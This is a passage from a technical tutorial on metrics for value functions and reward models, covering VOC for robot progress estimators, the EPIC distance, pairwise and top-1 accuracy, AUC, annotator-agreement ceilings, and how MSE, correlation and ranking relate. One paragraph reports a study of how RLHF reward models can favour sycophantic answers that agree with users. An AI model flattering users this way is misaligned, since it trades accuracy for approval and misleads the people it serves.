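Ma and colleagues also found that when a general vision-language model saw the frames in their original order, it tended to give steadily rising values regardless of what happened in the video. Its VOC was about equally high for successful and failed attempts. To prevent this, they shuffled all frames except the first before asking for values. With this change, counting videos with a VOC above 0.5 as successes was right 71% of the time on simulated tasks where about half the attempts succeeded.

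Some evidence suggests that VOC predicts how useful a model's values are in training. Ma and colleagues trained robots on demonstrations of seven real tasks, giving more weight to actions followed by a rise in predicted value. Among the five tasks with a VOC between 0.43 and 0.73, the weighting improved the success rate on four and made no difference on one. On the other two, with VOCs of 0.09 and 0.19, it lowered the success rate. But each result comes from only ten trials.

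A clock gets a perfect VOC without looking at the video, because it outputs elapsed time, which VOC uses as the ground truth. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) included a clock as a control when they tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 real-robot videos, many of them showing failures. They also labelled when each part of a task was achieved or lost, which allowed two further tests. The first computes Kendall's tau between the final scores and the actual outcomes of different attempts at the same task. The second uses F1 to measure how well an evaluator detects lost progress. F1 is high only if the evaluator catches most of the real drops and raises few false alarms.

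| Evaluator | VOC | Tau for final outcomes | F1 for lost progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The clock's score never goes down, and every video gets the same final score, so the clock cannot rank outcomes. RoboReward detected only 4% of the drops, partly because it has five grades and most changes are too small to change the grade. VLAC-Cut had a lower VOC but detected lost progress better. On videos in which progress dropped or the task remained unfinished, the scores from nearly two thirds of the evaluators usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

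An evaluator that detects drops poorly can still be useful. Liang and colleagues found that fully completed tasks were about twice as common in the 10% of videos that RoboReward scored highest as in a random selection. That is good enough for filtering training data, but not for rewarding a robot at every step.

Liang and colleagues compute VOC with Pearson's r, whereas Ma and colleagues use a rank correlation. An estimator whose values always rise, but quickly at first and slowly later, scores 1 with rank correlation and less than 1 with Pearson's r. VOC scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

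Reversing the video is a simple way to detect a value function that only tracks elapsed time. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, play each successful video forward and then in reverse, and average the predictions' rank correlation with rising progress in the first half and with falling progress in the second. A function that only tracks time scores 1 in the first half and −1 in the second, for an average of 0. TOPReward-32B, which uses the probability that a vision-language model answers "True" when asked whether the task is complete, fell from a VOC of 0.94 on forward videos to 0.25 on this test. GPT-6.1 Sol fell only from 0.99 to 0.96, but it was prompted to lower its estimate if completed work was undone. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) scores reversed videos separately, and in one comparison the older GPT-5.2 had a VOC of 0.78 forward and 0.11 in reverse.

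A reversed video is still artificial, since real setbacks, such as a dropped cup, happen forward in time. Liu and colleagues therefore also filmed attempts in which the robot makes a mistake and then ignores it, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. An estimator passes only if its values move in the right direction at every stage, for example down at the mistake, up during the attempted correction and down again when the attempt fails. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33% of these tests despite its near-perfect VOC, and the best model passed 39%. An estimator that chose each direction by coin flip would pass about 17%.

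These results support using VOC only as a check on clean successes, which is how *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses it, with separate tests for retries and failures. Ma and colleagues mention that VOC also suits tasks such as wiping and stirring poorly, because the same movements recur and the frames have no unique order. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) uses a correlation between estimated progress and time as the reward for training policies. It reports that this reward depends on the length of the video window and can be high for attempts that make no progress.

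### EPIC: comparing reward functions

A useless predictor can have a high correlation, as the clock example shows. Two functions that reward individual steps can also have a low correlation even though their total rewards match exactly. Suppose one function gives rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for the three steps of a task, and another gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their correlation is −0.76, but both sets of rewards add up to 1.

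They differ by potential shaping, which gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is 1 and the four states along the path have potentials of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0. In the sum over the path, the two middle potentials are each added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. This shaping changes when the reward arrives but not which policies are optimal.

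*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such differences. Researchers usually test a learned reward function by training a policy on it and watching the result, but a good result can be misleading. If a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and the learned function ranks them A, C, B, the trained policy still chooses A. The mistake appears only when A becomes unavailable and the policy chooses C over B.

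EPIC first converts each reward function $R$ to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\,\bar m$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for moving from $s$ to a random state by a random action, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. The draws are independent and come from fixed distributions. If shaping has subtracted $\Phi(s)$ from the reward, it has lowered $m(s)$ by the same amount, so subtracting $m(s)$ adds $\Phi(s)$ back. The term $\gamma\, m(s')$ removes $\gamma\Phi(s')$, and the last term cancels the averages that remain. Two functions that differ only by shaping therefore have the same standard form.

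EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation $r$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1. Multiplying all rewards by 10 doesn't change the distance either, because positive scaling doesn't affect Pearson's r.

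A small distance limits the regret, which is the true return lost by optimising the learned function $\hat R$ instead of the true one $R$. For a discount factor below 1 and finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \leq \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R, \hat R)$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true rewards, and $K$ measures how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions that optimal policies make. At every time step, a transition can be at most $K$ times as likely under the optimal policy for either function as it is in the coverage distribution. With 100 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, $K$ can be as large as 40,000.

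The bound is loose even with ideal coverage. If every reward is +1 or −1, two policies' returns can differ by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$. With $K = 1$, the smallest possible value, the bound is below this maximum only if the distance is under 1/8, which requires a correlation above 0.97. A large distance also does not prove that the learned function will do harm. If the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same return, so the regret is zero for any reward function.

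EPIC also depends on the rewards assigned to impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping from one side of a room to the other, because its standard form samples states independently. Gleave and colleagues include these transitions deliberately, since a transition that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function has never been trained on such transitions and gives inaccurate rewards for them. The measured distance may then reflect errors that no policy in that environment would encounter.

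## Pairwise ranking accuracy

Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order. It can be used when people have only said which of two poems they prefer and have given no number to compare a prediction with. A reward model orders such a pair correctly if it gives the preferred poem the higher score. The metric also works when the ground truth is numerical. The critic in the five-state example orders nine of the ten pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 90%.

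Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define the metric through the signs of the differences. For a set $P$ of pairs, it is

$$\text{acc} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} \mathbb{1}\left[\operatorname{sign}(\hat V_i - \hat V_j) = \operatorname{sign}(V_i - V_j)\right]$$

The sign is 1, 0 or −1, and the bracket equals 1 if the two signs match and 0 otherwise. Random scores have an accuracy of 50% on average.

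### Ties

Under this definition, predicting equal values for two items that differ in value counts as an error. A predictor that gives everything the same score therefore gets 0%, although a program choosing at random between tied items would be right half the time. Some researchers drop tied pairs instead, and others count them as half right.

Whether ties count as wrong or are dropped can change how models rank. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 8,000 pairs of generated videos in which one video is worse by construction, for instance because its frames are out of order. LiFT gives equal scores in 61% of the pairs. Its accuracy is 19.5% if ties count as wrong and 50.7% if they are dropped. VisionReward, which ties on 21% of pairs, moves from seventh to second place among nine models when ties are dropped.

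Dropping ties favours a predictor that gives different scores only when the pair is easy. Counting each tie as half correct avoids this and keeps the chance level at 50%. LiFT would then score about 50%.

Ties mostly come from coarse scores. LiFT produces only ten different scores and gives 40% of the videos the same one, while the models that rarely tie produce about 15,000 different scores. A general vision-language model, asked to rate each video with a digit from 0 to 9, tied on about half the pairs. Li and colleagues removed nearly all of these ties by averaging the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

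The ground truth can contain ties too. A reward model with finely graded scores almost never produces an exact tie, so it would get nearly every truly equal pair wrong. People also apply the label "equal" inconsistently. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements between human annotators had one annotator marking a tie and the other making a clear choice.

### Picking the best of several

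Top-1 accuracy is how often the item with the highest prediction is also the best in its set. With $K$ candidates, the chance level is $1/K$, or 12.5% for eight.

To succeed with eight candidates, the best one must outscore seven rivals at once, and a single large overestimate among them is enough to cause an error. Suppose the seven rivals are equally good and the prediction errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, as in the derivation of the Bradley-Terry model. If the best candidate outscores any one rival with probability $p$, it outscores all of them with probability

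$$\frac{p}{p + (K-1)(1-p)}$$

| Accuracy against one rival | Top-1 among 4 | Top-1 among 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 70% | 44% | 25% |
| 80% | 57% | 36% |
| 90% | 75% | 56% |
| 95% | 86% | 73% |

A top-1 accuracy of 90% among eight candidates would require an accuracy of 98.4% against a single rival. Multiplying seven probabilities of 0.9 gives 48%, which is lower than the 56% in the table because the seven comparisons all involve the best candidate's score and so are not independent. If that score is high enough to beat one rival, it probably beats the others.

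*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses this harder format for most of its test, with one correct and three incorrect answers per prompt. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. By the formula above, the format alone would lower a score of 90% to 75%, but the prompts are also new, so the drop reflects both changes.

### Successes and failures

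Each attempt at a maths problem either succeeds or fails, so many pairs of attempts have the same outcome. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) uses only pairs of one success and one failure. It is the share of these pairs in which the success has the higher predicted value, counting each tie as half. Random predictions give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of successes with predictions above a threshold against the share of failures above it, as the threshold is lowered. Suppose two successful solutions have predictions of 0.9 and 0.6, and three failed ones have 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Each failure adds a strip of width 1/3 to the area under the curve, and the strip's height is the share of successes with higher predictions. The heights are 1/2, 1 and 1, so the area is 5/6. Counting pairs of one success and one failure gives the same result,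 since five of the six pairs are in the right order.

Unlike MSE, the AUC does not depend on how common success is, so adding more failures with the same distribution of predictions leaves it unchanged. But a pooled AUC also compares successes on one problem with failures on another. Critic X from the previous section predicts 0.8 for every step in an easy problem and 0.2 for every step in a hard one. With equally many attempts from each step, its pooled AUC is 0.80, although its AUC within each problem is only 0.5. Even a critic that predicts every true value exactly gets a pooled AUC of 0.84, because attempts from high-value steps sometimes fail and attempts from low-value steps sometimes succeed.

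### Why reward models are scored on pairs

Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt does not change the Bradley-Terry loss. For example, suppose the model scores two outputs 2 and 0 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. The predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring output is 88% for the first prompt and 73% for the second. Adding 10 to both scores for the second prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, but both of its outputs now score higher than either output for the first prompt. No number of comparisons within prompts can show whether the original or the shifted scores are right.

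The distance from the true reward and the correlation across prompts therefore have no definite value until someone fixes these constants. Pairwise accuracy within prompts is the same for both versions. It also only requires annotators to choose between two responses, not to agree on what a score of 7 means.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

Annotators often disagree, so even a perfect reward model would not reach 100%. How high it could get depends on the kind of disagreement. Suppose each annotator picks the better output with probability $r$ in every pair, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability

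$$A = r^2 + (1-r)^2$$

If each annotator independently labels a pair correctly with probability $r = 0.8$, two annotators agree on 68% of pairs, while a perfect reward model would match a single annotator's labels on 80%. Agreement between annotators is lower because either of them can be wrong.

Now suppose instead that everyone agrees on 36% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Two annotators again agree on 68%, but this time a perfect reward model also reaches only 68%. These are the two extremes. In general, for labels from single annotators and an agreement rate of $A$,

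$$A \;\leq\; \text{ceiling} \;\leq\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 68% is realistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If we ignore the option to call two answers equal, the formula gives a ceiling between 68% and 80% on the accuracy of predicting one session's choices.

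*TripScore* (2025), a study of travel plans written by language models, assumes that annotators are equally likely to mislabel any item. Its annotators agreed on 71.7% of three-way labels, which under this assumption means that each was right 83.9% of the time. Correcting for their errors raises the tested model's accuracy from 60.3% to 68.9%. If the annotators disagreed mainly on items that were hard to judge, this correction overstates the model's accuracy.

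Asking several people about each pair and taking the majority vote reduces random errors. If three annotators each independently pick the better output 80% of the time, their majority is right for about 90% of pairs. But voting doesn't help when the two outputs are equally good. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts compare each pair of research reports and used the majority vote as the label. They kept only the two best reports for each query, so many of the comparisons were probably close.

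Raters can also disagree because their tastes differ. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked panels of five professional designers to compare AI-generated graphic designs. They put the ceiling for a single rater at 74.1%. The model they trained reached 61.1%, a little under halfway from chance to that ceiling, and none of nine existing models exceeded 55%.

### Which pairs the test contains

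Pairwise accuracy depends on both the predictor and the set of pairs it is tested on. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the top reward models exceeded 95% on RewardBench, while the best result on the more difficult RM-Bench was 70.1%, and 56.1% on its hardest part.

Pairwise ranking accuracy depends partly on how much the two items differ. Li and colleagues made some of the worse videos in their pairs by running the generator for fewer refinement steps than the 50 it used for the better ones. Cutting the steps for these worse videos from 16 to 8 made their flaws more visible and raised the accuracy of eight of the nine reward models by 7 to 14 points.

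Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) measure this effect directly in *Rewarding DINO*. Their model scores a robot's progress from two camera images, and a simulator supplies the true reward. They leave out pairs whose rewards differ by less than 1% of the task's reward range and group the rest by the size of the difference. Accuracy is above 80% for differences between 0.06 and 0.7 of the range, and lower for smaller ones. It also falls for differences above 0.7. The demonstration robots move at random after solving a task, so an object may slip from the gripper. The reward then changes sharply, even though the images just before and after look almost the same.

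These pairs can come from different attempts at a task. Krack and colleagues also compute Kendall's tau within single attempts. They describe this as comparing consecutive frames, but their formula includes all pairs of frames in the attempt. Frames from one attempt tend to have similar rewards, which makes them harder to rank, especially when the robot moves at random and achieves little.

The model learned to score opening a drawer and was then tested on closing one, and the results differed between the two sets of pairs. Accuracy across attempts fell from 0.93 to 0.51, which is close to chance. Tau within attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.47, still well above its chance level of 0.

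A predictor can also do well on a set of pairs by using a shortcut. Many video benchmarks pair the outputs of different generators. Li and colleagues predicted 74% to 78% of human choices on three such benchmarks using only which two generators had made the videos and how often each had beaten the other before. This method was more accurate than VideoReward, the best reward model in their own test. Of eleven models, PickScore ranked first on pairs from different generators but eighth at telling a video from a version with its frames shuffled, where it scored 45%. VideoReward ranked eighth on pairs from different generators and first on the shuffled-frame test.

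For value functions, the two items in a pair can differ in the question or in the policy. Zhang and colleagues test V0, which predicts a language model's success rate, on pairs with the same question and two snapshots of the model from different points in training. A predictor that ignores the policy gives both snapshots the same value and scores 50%. But a predictor that ignores the question can still score well, because the stronger snapshot usually has the higher success rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure the AUC across different questions for one snapshot, where a predictor that ignores the question scores 0.5.

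The table shows results for snapshots of the language model Qwen3-4B, on questions that could also appear in the predictors' training data.

| Predictor | MSE | AUC across questions | Accuracy across snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional value model | 0.098 | 0.898 | 0.600 |
| Value model retrained from scratch at each step | 0.213 | 0.710 | 0.792 |
| V0 | 0.098 | 0.904 | 0.884 |

The conventional value model matches V0 on MSE and nearly matches it on AUC, but it is much worse at identifying which snapshot is stronger. Retraining from scratch improves this ranking but worsens MSE and AUC.

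### The size of the gap

Pairwise accuracy weights all misranked pairs equally, regardless of the gap between their values. Ranking a step with a value of 0.50 above one with 0.51 lowers accuracy as much as ranking a step with a value of 0.1 above one with 0.9.

A predictor can therefore be right in most comparisons and still lead to worse choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that answers agreeing with the user can win almost every comparison and still have a lower average reward than the other answers. For example, suppose 95% of the agreeing answers have a reward of 3 and 5% have a reward of −100, while all other answers have a reward of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge prefers the agreeing answer in about 90% of comparisons. A reward model that always ranks agreeing answers higher also agrees with the judge about 90% of the time, but choosing the answers it ranks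 higher gives an average reward of −2.15, compared with 0 for the other answers.

If the true values are known, one can weight each pair by its gap:

$$\text{acc}_w = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in P} |V_i - V_j|\;\mathbb{1}[\text{right order}]}{\sum_{(i,j)\in P} |V_i - V_j|}$$

For a test with only the two pairs above, one error gives an ordinary accuracy of 50%, whichever pair it affects. The weighted accuracy is 99% if the error is in the close pair and 1% if it is in the other pair. One minus the weighted accuracy is the value lost by always choosing the item with the higher prediction, as a fraction of the largest possible loss. Random scores still have a weighted accuracy of 50% on average.

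Choices alone don't contain these weights, but graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" are a rough substitute. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on such labels, which made the models' predictions more cautious when a preference was weak. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on the "much better" pairs, mainly because people repeated those choices more reliably. This effectively gives all slight preferences a weight of zero.

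Other measures use the size of the gap between predictions. Lv and colleagues report the average score difference between the preferred and the rejected report, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. This measures how consistently a scorer separates the two, but not how much better the preferred report is. One part of *RewardBench 2* uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it gets further credit if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. A model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" can therefore lose points even if it ranks both above every wrong answer.

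## How the three metrics are related, with a worked example

A perfect predictor gets the best possible score on value-prediction error, correlation and pairwise ranking accuracy. An imperfect predictor can score well on one metric and badly on another, and two states with three actions each are enough to produce every kind of disagreement.

### Three predictors and a constant

Suppose a language model is partway through two maths problems, one in state A and one in state B, and can continue each with one of three steps. The constant in the last row is the average of the six true values.

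| | Steps in state A | Steps in state B |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Predictor 1 | 0.68, 0.70, 0.72 | 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 |
| Predictor 2 | 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 | 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 |
| Predictor 3 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 |
| Constant | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 |

Predictor 1 predicts the average of each state exactly but reverses the order of the steps. Predictor 2 orders the steps correctly but gives the high values to the wrong state. Predictor 3 outputs the true value minus 0.5. Its negative outputs can't be probabilities, but they still work as scores.

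| | MSE | Pearson's r | Explained variance | Correct pairs within states | Correct pairs overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 0.0096 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0 of 6 | 9 of 15 |
| Predictor 2 | 0.44 | −0.94 | −5.28 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Predictor 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 15 of 15 |
| Constant | 0.069 | undefined | 0 | all tied | all tied |

A program that takes the step with the highest prediction in each state does worst with predictor 1, which has the lowest MSE. It picks the steps worth 0.6 and 0.1, each worth 0.2 less than the best step in its state, while a random choice would lose 0.1 on average. With predictor 2 or 3, it picks the best step in both states. The constant predictor has a lower MSE than either of them, although it can't help the program choose between steps.

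If the program can instead pick any of the six steps, predictor 2 becomes the worst. It leads the program to a step worth 0.3, a loss of 0.5, while predictor 1 leads it to a step worth 0.6.

### Splitting the mean squared error

The MSE is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Let $b$ be the average error, or offset, and let $s_{\text{pred}}$ and $s_{\text{true}}$ be the standard deviations of the predictions and the true values. The variance of a difference follows from the two variances and the correlation, so

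$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + s_{\text{pred}}^2 + s_{\text{true}}^2 - 2r\,s_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{true}}$$

Adding and subtracting $r^2 s_{\text{true}}^2$ turns this into three squares:

$$\text{MSE} = \underbrace{b^2}_{\text{offset}} + \underbrace{(s_{\text{pred}} - r\,s_{\text{true}})^2}_{\text{scale}} + \underbrace{(1-r^2)\,s_{\text{true}}^2}_{\text{correlation}}$$

Subtracting a constant from all predictions removes the offset term. Stretching or shrinking the predictions around their average removes the scale term. The correlation term remains after the best shift and rescaling, so a high correlation means that this correction could make the MSE small, even if the MSE is large beforehand.

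Predictor 3's MSE comes entirely from the offset term, and nearly all of predictor 1's comes from the correlation term. For predictor 2, the scale term contributes 0.427 of the 0.439 MSE. Because its correlation is negative, the best rescaling multiplies its predictions by a negative number, about −0.61. After this rescaling and a shift, its MSE would be 0.0075, lower than predictor 1's. But the negative factor would reverse the order of its predictions within each state, so all six pairs it had ranked correctly would become wrong.

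The scale term is zero when the standard deviation of the predictions is $r$ times that of the true values. With a correlation of 0.5, a critic therefore gets its lowest MSE when its predictions vary half as much as the true values. If they vary as much as the true values, its MSE is $s_{\text{true}}^2$, the same as for the best constant prediction, even though the critic's predictions contain information about which states are better.

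Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, group the same sum differently, with $(s_{\text{pred}} - s_{\text{true}})^2$ as the scale term and $2\,s_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{true}}(1-r)$ as the correlation term. They use this grouping to explain a pattern in how neural networks learn to predict numbers. In all eight datasets of one experiment, correlation stopped improving while the MSE kept falling, although the training loss rewarded both. Training can lower the MSE by correcting the average and spread of the predictions, which doesn't affect the correlation. A falling loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a critic is getting better at comparing states.

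### From correlation to pairwise accuracy

Predictor 1 has a correlation of 0.93 and orders only 60% of all pairs correctly. On data of a more regular shape, correlation determines pairwise accuracy exactly. If predictions and true values are jointly normal, so that a plot of one against the other is an oval cloud that is densest in the middle, then

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r, \qquad \text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1+\tau}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

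*Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) calls the formula for tau "Greiner's relation" and traces it to a 1909 paper.

The formula has a geometric explanation. Take two random items. Let $D$ be the difference between their true values and $\hat D$ the difference between their predictions, each divided by its standard deviation. These differences are jointly normal too, with the same correlation $r$, so

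$$\hat D = rD + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is normal noise unrelated to $D$. In a plot of $Z$ against $D$ the cloud is perfectly round, and the share of points in any wedge around the centre is the wedge's angle divided by 360°. $D$ changes sign at one line through the centre and $\hat D$ at another, and the angle $\theta$ between the lines has cosine $r$. The predictor gets a pair wrong when the point falls in one of the two opposite wedges between the lines. This happens with probability $2\theta/360°$. For $r = 0.5$ the angle is 60°, so a third of the pairs are wrong and 67% are right.

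| Pearson's r | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 95% |

Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about as much pairwise ranking accuracy as raising it from 0 to 0.3. An accuracy of 57%, which *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports for a critic comparing candidate actions, would correspond to a correlation of only 0.22.

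*Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) proves that the formula holds for all elliptical distributions, which include the normal distribution and others with more extreme values. The formula may also be approximately right for other distributions. In one example from *On the Kendall Correlation Coefficient* (2015), r is 1/3 and the formula gives a tau of 0.216, close to the actual value of 0.222. But *On eigenvalues of a high-dimensional Kendall's rank correlation matrix with dependence* (2021) notes that no explicit formula connects r and tau in general.

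The formula can be badly wrong when the relationship is curved. *Dependence in elliptical partial correlation graphs* (2020) explains that an increasing transformation of normal data leaves tau unchanged, so the formula still holds for the correlation before the transformation but not for the one measured afterwards. Suppose the true values $V$ follow a standard normal distribution and a predictor outputs $e^{2V}$. The predictor ranks every pair correctly, but r is only 0.27 because a few huge predictions dominate its calculation. With that r, the formula gives an accuracy of 59% instead of 100%.

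Clusters cause the opposite mistake, making the formula overestimate accuracy. Predictor 1's six points form two clumps instead of one oval, and the formula gives an accuracy of 88% from their pooled correlation of 0.93, while the actual accuracy is 60%.

### From small errors to the right order

A limit on the size of the errors gives a guarantee for individual pairs, whatever the shape of the data. Suppose no prediction is off by more than $e$, and item $i$ is truly better than item $j$ by more than $2e$. In the worst case, the prediction for $i$ is too low by $e$ and the prediction for $j$ is too high by $e$. Even then,

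$$\hat V_i - \hat V_j \;\geq\; (V_i - V_j) - 2e \;>\; 0$$

so the pair is in the right order.

Predictor 1's largest error is 0.12, so it must correctly order any pair of steps whose true values differ by more than 0.24. Every step in state A is better than every step in state B by at least 0.3, so predictor 1 gets those nine pairs right. Steps within a state differ by only 0.1 or 0.2, so their order isn't guaranteed, and predictor 1 gets all six of those pairs wrong.

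In practice one usually knows the average error, not the largest. A weaker statement is still possible. To reverse a pair with a true gap of at least $g$, the two errors must differ by at least $g$. For two items drawn at random, the squared difference between their errors averages twice the variance of the errors, so by Chebyshev's inequality

$$\text{share of pairs that are reversed and have a gap of at least } g \;\leq\; \frac{2\operatorname{Var}(\hat V - V)}{g^2}$$

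With an error variance of 0.01, at most 12.5% of all pairs can have a true gap of 0.4 or more and still be ranked in the wrong order. The offset doesn't affect this limit because it doesn't contribute to the variance.

When each attempt either succeeds or fails, a similar limit applies to the AUC, the share of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher prediction. The true success probabilities give the highest AUC any predictor can reach. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, show that a predictor falls short of it in proportion to the total true gap of the pairs it reverses. This is the same weighting as in gap-weighted pairwise accuracy. A reversed pair's gap is never larger than its two errors combined, which leads to the bounds in Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*:

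$$\text{AUC}_{\text{best}} - \text{AUC} \;\leq\; \frac{\text{MAE}}{p(1-p)} \;\leq\; \frac{\sqrt{\text{MSE}}}{p(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the overall success rate, and the errors are distances from the true probabilities, not from single outcomes.

If attempts from the six steps are equally common, $p$ is 0.45. Predictor 1 has an MAE of 0.08, so its AUC can be at most 0.32 below the best possible. Its AUC is actually 0.71, only 0.09 below the best possible 0.80, because the pairs it reverses have small gaps. The bound is much weaker when successes are rare. At a success rate of 5%, even an MAE of 0.01 allows an AUC loss of up to 0.21.

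Neither bound guarantees high pairwise accuracy, since the rewards in most pairs may be nearly equal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) constructs such a case. With illustrative numbers, suppose one output in ten has a reward of 1 and the rest have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.005. A reward model scores each output by randomly adding 0.01 to its true reward or subtracting 0.01 from it. Its MSE is 0.0001 and its correlation is above 0.999, yet it ranks about 20% of all pairs wrongly. Choosing by its scores would still lose almost no reward, because the rewards in any misranked pair differ by at most 0.005.

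### Nothing follows in reverse

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have arbitrarily large errors. Sriraman and Block give the example of a model that multiplies every true reward by a positive constant. This preserves the order of the rewards, but the squared error grows without limit as the constant grows.

Predictions with a lower error can still rank states less accurately. In *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, Weaver and Baxter (1999) consider two states with true values of 10 and 5. Predictions of 15 and 0 put the states in the right order, although each is off by 5. Predictions of 7 and 8 are each off by only 3, but they put the states in the wrong order.

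Training on squared error can even replace a correct order with a wrong one. In another example from the same paper, an agent moves between states A and B and gets a reward only when it stays in B. With a discount factor of 0.5, the true values under the best policy are 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B. The value function has one adjustable weight $w$ and outputs $2w$ for A and $w$ for B. It can rank B higher only if $w$ is negative, but then both predictions are negative and far from the true values. Weaver and Baxter started training at $w = -10$, where the order was right. Training moved the weight to 0.88, which minimises the squared error. The predictions are then 1.76 for A and 0.88 for B, so an agent using them heads for the worse state.

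Such a rigid value function is artificial, but Weaver and Baxter also observed the effect in backgammon. They had a partly trained network play games without updating it, and trained a copy on those games. To measure the copy's value error, they played out 2,000 positions 200 times each. During training, the copy's win rate against a standard opponent dropped from 46% to 30%. Its value error rose at first, then fell by half while the win rate kept dropping.

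The decline can be temporary. In about half of the self-play training runs, the networks had a similar dip in strength but recovered and ended up about as strong as the others.

### Why the metrics disagree

Each error in the two-state example is the sum of three parts: the offset common to all six predictions, a part shared by the three steps in a state, and a part specific to one step. The mean squares of these three parts add up to the MSE.

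| | Offset | Shared within a state | Specific to a step | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0096 | 0.0096 |
| Predictor 2 | 0.0042 | 0.4290 | 0.0054 | 0.4387 |
| Predictor 3 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0 | 0.2500 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0067 | 0.0692 |

Only step-specific errors can change the order of steps within a state. They make up all of predictor 1's MSE, barely 1% of predictor 2's and none of predictor 3's, which comes entirely from offset.

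Predictor 2's step-specific error comes entirely from its scale. It spaces its steps 0.01 apart instead of 0.1, but still ranks all six pairs correctly. Predictor 1's step-specific error is less than twice as large, but it comes from ranking steps in reverse order.

An inaccurate value function can support excellent decisions when its errors are similar for all the items being compared. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself and reached the level of the world's best players. Its estimates of a position's value were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, although choosing a good move often depends on much smaller differences. Tesauro explains that all candidate moves start from the same position and lead to similar-looking ones, so the program misjudges them by nearly the same amount.

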